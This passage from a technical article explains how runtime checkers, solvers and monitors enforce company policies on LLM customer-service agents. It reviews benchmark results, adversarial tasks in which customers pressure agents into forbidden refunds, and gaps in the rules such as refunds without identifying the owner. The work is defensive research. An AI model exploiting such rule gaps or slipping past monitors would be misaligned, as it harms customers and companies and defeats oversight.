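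2. A model turns the examples into tests and writes a guard function for each tool. It revises the function until all tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

The guard runs just before its tool and can read the arguments, the conversation and the company's data. If it finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested the guards on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent's success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it completed in all ten attempts rose from 23% to 50%. But the guards contained errors. They passed an average of 75% of the handwritten tests for each tool when a model performed both steps, and 82% when people linked the policy to the tools. A generated test can also repeat the model's misreading of the policy, and the guard then passes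 the test while enforcing the wrong rule.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model extracts rules from a policy. In one case, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no agent could have made a first call. Other rules referred to arguments the tool did not have, or required the user's confirmation just to check a flight's status.

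Their compiler, NOMOS, checks for such defects before deployment. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for τ²-bench's airline tasks and 13% for its retail tasks. A solver could find the authentication problem by testing whether any run that follows the rules contains a call, but NOMOS needs only the rules, the list of tools with their arguments, and fixed tables describing the conditions rules can use. A second check replays the finished rules on old runs to find rules that block legitimate work. During development, it found a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs.

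At runtime, the gate decides in microseconds without a language model or a solver. With the gate, the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The total number of data-changing calls on the airline tasks also fell, from 353 to 116, so part of the effect is that the agent changed less data. Yu and colleagues report that the agent completed airline tasks more consistently, so it did not become less useful overall.

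Formal tools can give stronger assurance before deployment. Yu and colleagues describe VeriGuard, which generates policy code and proves that it meets a formal contract, using a Python verifier from a family of tools that rely on an SMT solver. ContrAgent uses Z3 at this stage to check that numeric conditions are consistent. A two-minute query is harmless here because no customer is waiting for the answer.

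### Choosing an engine

A single system can combine these methods. The shop could enforce Rule 1 with the short program above and Rules 2 and 3 with a combined automaton for each order. It could also use a solver before deployment to look for conflicts. It would need a solver during the run only if it added rules that connect several orders, or if some facts were still missing when the agent proposed a call.

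| Kind of rule or task | Unknown at check time | Suitable engine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one call, such as a maximum refund | Nothing | Ordinary code | The check is a single comparison. |
| Order of tools, without data | Nothing about the past | Automaton | Each call takes one step, however long the trace is. |
| Precondition that compares data across calls (Rule 1) | Nothing | Ordinary code or a first-order monitor | The check looks up a stored value. |
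| Time limit, such as consent within 24 hours | Nothing, if events include the time | First-order monitor | MonPoly's rules can include time limits. |
| Obligation for each object (Rule 2) | Later calls | One automaton copy per object | The state shows whether the obligation is open. |
| Obligation and prohibition that can conflict for one object (Rules 2 and 3) | Later calls | Combined automaton | A program can find the dead states in advance. |
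| Conflict that involves several objects or future values | Later calls and their arguments | SMT solver with future steps | Separate automaton copies miss the conflict. |
| Rule about a fact that the checker lacks | A present value | A lookup if possible, otherwise an SMT solver | The solver can test whether every possible value is safe. |
| Suggestion after a blocked call | A permitted argument | SMT solver | Several rules may restrict the same argument. |
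| Test of the rules for contradictions | The whole run | SMT solver, before deployment | The search can be slow without delaying the agent. |

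## Finding mistakes in the rules and measuring the result

A solver, an automaton and ordinary code all enforce the rules that somebody wrote down, including any mistakes in them. The shop's first two rules already contain one. Rule 1 restricts `get_order`, and Rule 2 requires a log entry after every refund, but neither requires the agent to identify anyone before it pays out money. This run satisfies both:

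```
refund(51, card), log_refund(51)
```

The mistake is easy to miss because each rule is right on its own. Developers can look for such gaps by examining the rules or the behavior of agents running under them.

### Four translations of an airline policy

Winston and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a translation can fail. They took the τ²-bench airline policy, a 1,242-word document about cancellations, rebooking and compensation, and tried four ways of translating it into input for Z3.

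| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the solver input directly. | Code that consistently failed | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model also receives Z3's error messages and repairs its code. | 50 to 60 lines that ran | Many essential rules were missing. |
| Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool in Bedrock translates the policy. | About 600 lines, covering around 95% of the policy according to an LLM judge | Many rules were too loose. |
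| The same tool gets custom instructions, and people revise the output. | The version used in the experiment | It required manual work. |

Running without errors is a poor test of the rules, as the second method shows, because Z3 reports undefined symbols but can't detect that the model left out a paragraph of the policy. In the fourth method, people added missing definitions, converted timestamps and tightened rules that allowed too much.

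One of the loose rules concerned cancellations within 24 hours of booking. Let `age` be the age of the booking in hours. Leaving out the policy's other grounds for cancelling, such as insurance, the loose and corrected versions are:

```
Loose:      age ≤ 24  →  allowed
Corrected:  age ≤ 24  ↔  allowed
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". Suppose a customer wants to cancel a booking that is 120 hours old. The left side of the loose rule is false, so the rule holds whether `allowed` is true or false. The solver can set `allowed` to true and return SAT, and the cancellation goes through. People read "you may cancel within 24 hours" to mean "and not afterward", but the loose rule doesn't imply that.

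The strict query from the section on guarantees, which permits a call only if the policy implies it is allowed, would have blocked this cancellation. But it would block every cancellation if the translator made the opposite mistake and wrote only "allowed → age ≤ 24". The corrected rule works with both queries.

Winston and colleagues found loose rules by running the benchmark and repairing the rules that let violations through. A developer can find this one without running an agent, by asking the solver whether the policy permits a case that it should forbid:

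```
policy and allowed and age > 24 and no other ground applies
```

The answer should be UNSAT. With the loose rule it is SAT.

### What the airline checker achieved

Winston and colleagues then tested the finished rules on the 50 airline tasks, with four trials per task. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and GPT-4o extracted the values for the solver. When the solver returned UNSAT, the agent received the unsatisfiable core as an explanation and could revise its plan up to three times before control returned to the user.

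Without the checker, about half of the agent's write calls (calls that change data) were invalid. With it, the share fell to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct write calls. The overall success rate was similar, though slightly higher with the checker.

The results were also more consistent with the checker. The benchmark measures consistency by the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of its first k trials. As k rose from one to four, this share fell by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it. If these are relative drops, an agent that completes 50% of tasks in a single trial would complete 37% in all four trials with the checker and 30% without it.

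An invalid share of 29% is high for a system that checks every restricted call, and Winston and colleagues do not break it down. Some of these calls may have passed because a rule was missing or GPT-4o extracted a wrong value. The score seems to compare the agent's calls with those the task expects, so it may also count calls that were permitted but wrong for the task, such as booking a different flight from the one the customer wanted. The team had also repaired the rules using the same benchmark, which gave the rules an advantage they would not have in deployment.

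### Agent-C's scores

Kamath and colleagues wrote their rules by hand and tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They added 34 adversarial tasks, 17 per domain, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. In one, a customer demands a refund for a laptop that another person ordered and insists that both accounts are hers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer throughout.

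They used three main measures:

- Conformance is the share of runs that broke no rule.
- Utility is the share of runs that broke no rule and also completed the task.
- Harm is the share of adversarial runs in which the agent did what the malicious customer wanted.

The table shows conformance and utility on the ordinary tasks and harm on the adversarial ones. All the agent models date from 2025, so the rows without a checker are weak evidence of how often current models break rules.

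| Agent | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility | Retail harm | Airline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no checker | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no checker | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% | 29% | 12% |
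| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, no checker | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

Agent-C's 100% conformance is the least informative result. Agent-C blocks every call that would break the formal rules, and conformance measures whether the finished trace follows the policy as encoded in those rules. A lower score would have pointed to a bug in the software, but a clause missing from the rules can't lower the score, so a perfect score doesn't show that the rules match the written policy.

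Utility is more informative than conformance, because a checker that blocked everything would have a utility close to zero. Agent-C doubled Qwen3-32B's utility in both domains, although AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks. DynaGuard blocked too much on the retail tasks. It doubled conformance, but the agent completed only 10% of the tasks within the rules.

The gains for the two stronger models were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of its unchecked airline runs, but Agent-C raised its airline utility by only 1.5 percentage points, less than one task out of 50. Stopping a violation therefore rarely turned a failed run into a successful one. Utility can also miss cases where checking leaves a customer worse off, because an unchecked run counts as a failure if the agent gives the customer what she asked for but breaks a rule. Kamath and colleagues do not report how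 often this happened, so some customers may have been worse off with the checker even where utility rose.

The paper's summary of its measures counts a run as harmful only if the agent made malicious calls and also broke the policy. Under that definition, 100% conformance guarantees 0% harm, even if a missing rule allowed the agent to make those calls. The team listed the malicious calls for each adversarial task by hand, so scoring those calls alone would test the rules independently.

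The adversarial tasks also don't test at least one known gap in the rules. As the section on writing rules explained, the printed refund rule accepts any payment id that contains `gift_card`, whether or not the card exists. Two adversarial tasks involve nonexistent gift cards, but in both the customer wants to change how an order is paid for, not to get a refund to the card for a delivered order. The set is small, too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 29% is 5 tasks out of 17, and even zero harmful outcomes in 34 independent tasks would be compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

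The abstract reports that Agent-C improved conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting values combine all 199 tasks, ordinary and adversarial. Without Agent-C, both models conformed in about 86% of runs on the ordinary tasks, but on the adversarial tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 35% and GPT-5 in 75%. The combined values therefore depend on how many adversarial tasks the team wrote. The abstract's utility figures are also five to six points higher than the averages calculated from the paper's tables.

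### Rules written by a language model

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them. The prompt contained the retail policy, the list of tools, the available state functions and a worked example for the tool that cancels an order. With the resulting rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

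The paper prints two versions of the rule for `get_user_details`, which returns a customer's profile. They are not equivalent, although the paper calls both correct. The handwritten rule requires that an earlier lookup returned the user whose profile the agent wants to open. The model's rule, as printed, requires only that an earlier lookup by email succeeded, so an agent could look up Ana and then open Ben's profile.

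The model's version also has a longer part, which joins six Before predicates with "or":

```
Before(cancel_pending_order, ..., get_user_details, ...)
or Before(modify_pending_order_address, ..., get_user_details, ...)
or ... four more tools that change orders
```

Each predicate requires the agent to read a profile before it uses one particular tool. Since a Before is vacuously true if its first tool never runs, the whole "or" is true whenever at least one of the six tools goes unused. Few runs would cancel, return and exchange orders and also change an address, a payment method and a list of items, so the longest part of the rule has almost no effect.

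The experiment could not reveal either problem because it used only ordinary tasks, in which customers ask about their own accounts, and left out the 17 adversarial retail tasks. The identical scores show that the model's rules did not block useful work on the ordinary tasks, but not that the rules would stop an attack.

The other evidence on model-written rules is also mixed. In the studies by Zwerdling and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, models produced many usable rules but also a substantial share of defective ones. A sensible workflow is to let a model write the first draft and then to test that draft thoroughly, assuming it contains mistakes.

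### VIGIL's detection results

Li and colleagues measured how many violations VIGIL detected, rather than task success. They collected 152 recorded runs and labeled 72 of them as violations by hand. The runs involved skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the plain-English rules in each skill's documentation into VIGIL's policy language, so the experiment also tested model-written rules.

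| System | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% |

Recall is the share of violations that a system found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. Progent, which compiles policies into lists of permitted calls, raised many false alarms because the written policies rarely list every safe command. The judge read the whole trace but still missed a third of the violations.

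VIGIL's lead over the judge depends on the kind of violation. Looking at the whole trace adds almost nothing when a single call reveals the violation, as it usually does on AgentDojo. There, VIGIL found 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge found 297 with 34.

VIGIL missed violations when the relevant steps produced no events, as in the archiving script that deleted its source files internally. It raised false alarms when the model mistranslated a rule. In one case, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for rescheduling a single appointment. The solver worked correctly in both this case and the archiving one.

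Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9% without the component that connects the arguments of commands and scripts to the fields of an event, and to 90.3% without the structured intermediate step in the translation. In this test, recording the right values therefore affected recall more than refining the translation did.

The recall figure probably overstates what a deployed monitor would achieve. Li and colleagues kept a violation in the test set only if a person could identify the responsible events from the trace, which excludes most hidden violations.

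Precision would also change in deployment, because almost half of the test runs were violations. If only 5% of a company's runs broke a rule, VIGIL would catch about 48 of the 50 violations in 1,000 runs but also flag about 95 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in three would be right. For a system that blocks calls, the false alarm rate of 10% is more useful than precision.

A second study covered 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and 34 were real violations. Some of them exposed defects in the written rules rather than in the agent's behavior:

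- An NVIDIA workflow set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive graphics processors after they failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.
- An example in Cloudflare's documentation broke the same package's rule about handling secrets.

### Using a solver to compare two descriptions

People found most of the mistakes described so far by reading rules or examining runs. Anand and colleagues automated part of this search in MANTRA, published in May 2026. MANTRA generates test tasks for agents from a procedure manual. For each task, GPT-5.4 writes two separate descriptions of correct behavior:

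- A set of checks on the trace, such as "the agent must call `check_inventory`".
- A model of the tools, which gives the conditions that must hold before each call and the changes the call makes.

MANTRA does not assume that either description is right. It asks Z3 for a trace on which they disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. The search runs in two directions:

```
Checks too loose?     all checks hold, but the trace breaks
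                      a tool's precondition

A check too strict?   the tool model and all other checks hold,
                      but the trace fails this check
```

In one task, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The agent must check the inventory and then assign a warehouse worker to fetch the item. The first version of the checks required both calls but did not specify their order, while the tool model allowed the assignment only after an inventory check. Z3 found a trace that assigned the worker before checking the inventory. The trace passed the checks but violated the tool model, so MANTRA added the missing rule about order.

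The solver finds the disagreement but can't determine which side is wrong. A language model decides that and proposes a small edit. Ordinary code then applies the edit and reruns the search. After five rounds, unresolved cases can go to a human reviewer.

Of 703 generated tasks, 297 passed both searches. Anand and colleagues inspected all of them and removed 12 for problems such as checks that required an exact piece of text. They found no case in which both descriptions contained the same mistake. Such mistakes remain the method's main weakness, because a single model wrote both descriptions, and the solver finds no disagreement if that model misreads a sentence the same way twice. Having a person or a different model write one of the descriptions should reduce the risk.

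The same search exposes the mistake in the shop's rules. Suppose someone who has not seen the rules writes a model of the `refund` tool and includes the precondition "the agent has identified the order's owner". Asked for a trace that satisfies Rules 1 and 2 but breaks this precondition, the solver can return the run from the start of this section. The shop then adds a rule:

```
Rule 6:  Before(refund(id=o, method=.*), True,
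                f:find_user(email=.*),
                output(f) == state(owner(o)))
```

Anand and colleagues also studied how agents fail on their tasks. Six models produced 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of them, the agent never made a call that the check needed, and in only 2% the agent made the right calls in the wrong order. Many of the missing calls were lookups that the manual required before a change. A test set for rules about order should therefore include many traces that lack the earlier step, not just traces with two steps swapped.

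### A test procedure

A developer can combine these lessons into four tests. The first two need only a solver, the third needs example traces, and the fourth needs a live agent.

**The solver can check whether all the rules can hold together.** The developer gives it the rules and the End axioms without any events. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the answer is UNSAT, no run can comply. The unsatisfiable core then shows which rules conflict. A SAT answer is weak evidence, because a run with no calls satisfies Rules 1, 2, 3 and 6. The developer should therefore also require a useful event, such as "the agent refunds some order". This would catch the faulty authentication rule that Yu and colleagues found, because only a run without calls satisfies that rule.

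**Check that each rule can be triggered and broken.** This takes two queries per rule:

```
Triggered:  all rules hold, and the rule's first tool runs
Broken:     the rule fails
```

Both queries should return SAT. The developer must also restrict the solver to tools that exist. Otherwise, if a rule contains the typo `get_orders`, the first query could return SAT because the solver is free to treat `get_orders` as a real tool. With the restriction, both queries return UNSAT, which reveals the typo.

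The trace that the solver finds for the second query can reveal a mistake in the rule. A single call to `get_order` is enough to break Rule 1. Breaking the six-part "or" in the model-written rule takes at least six calls, one to each tool, which strongly suggests that the rule does not have its intended meaning. If the solver returns "unknown", the developer can limit the length of the trace, since a violation found within the limit is still a violation.

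**Replay traces with known verdicts.** Good traces can come from successful runs that a person has reviewed. A simple way to produce bad ones is to change a good trace in one place. The table does this with Trace A and shows what Rules 1 and 2 make of each version:

| Change to Trace A | Correct verdict | Verdict under Rules 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept |
| Look up Ben instead of Ana | Reject `get_order(51)` | Reject `get_order(51)` |
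| Remove the lookup | Reject `get_order(51)` | Reject `get_order(51)` |
| Remove the lookup and `get_order` | Reject `refund(51, card)` | Accept |
| Remove the log entry | Reject the end of the run | Reject the end of the run |
| Add `log_refund(52)` | Reject `log_refund(52)` | Accept |

The two wrong verdicts reveal two gaps in the rules. Rule 6 closes the first. The second lets the agent record a refund that never happened. The shop can close it with a Before rule that requires a refund of the same order before each log entry.

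A bad trace should fail at the expected call and because of the expected rule. If it fails for another reason, the rule under test may still be wrong. Rules with limits need cases below, at and above the limit, such as bookings that are 23, 24 and 25 hours old, and a case where the booking's age is missing. Someone who did not write the rules should write some of the traces, and the developer should set a few aside until the rules are final. Otherwise, the rules may fit only the examples that shaped them. This is a concern with the airline rules, because Winston and colleagues repaired and tested them on the same benchmark.

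**Check that blocked runs can still finish.** The first three tests don't run an agent, so they can't show how one reacts to a rejection. For this, the developer runs the same tasks with and without the checker and counts:

- how many permitted tasks the agent completes, whether or not it breaks a rule
- how many runs recover after a rejection, either by completing the task or by handing the customer to a human employee
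- how many runs end in an error or with an open obligation
- how many rejections come from timeouts rather than from UNSAT answers

The tasks should include requests that the agent must refuse. Evaluators should define the forbidden outcome by the agent's calls or the final database state, not by the rules under test. Results for ordinary and adversarial tasks belong in separate columns. Repeating each task several times shows whether the agent is reliable, but it doesn't replace a larger set of tasks, because with 50 tasks, solving one more in every trial raises the score by two percentage points.

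When a run gets stuck, the developer can help find the cause by giving the solver the trace up to that point, without any proposed call. If the answer is UNSAT, the rules have left the agent no way to finish, and the developer should change them or add a way to hand over the case. If it is SAT, the rules still allow the agent to finish, and the cause is more likely to be the agent, its tools or an unhelpful error message.
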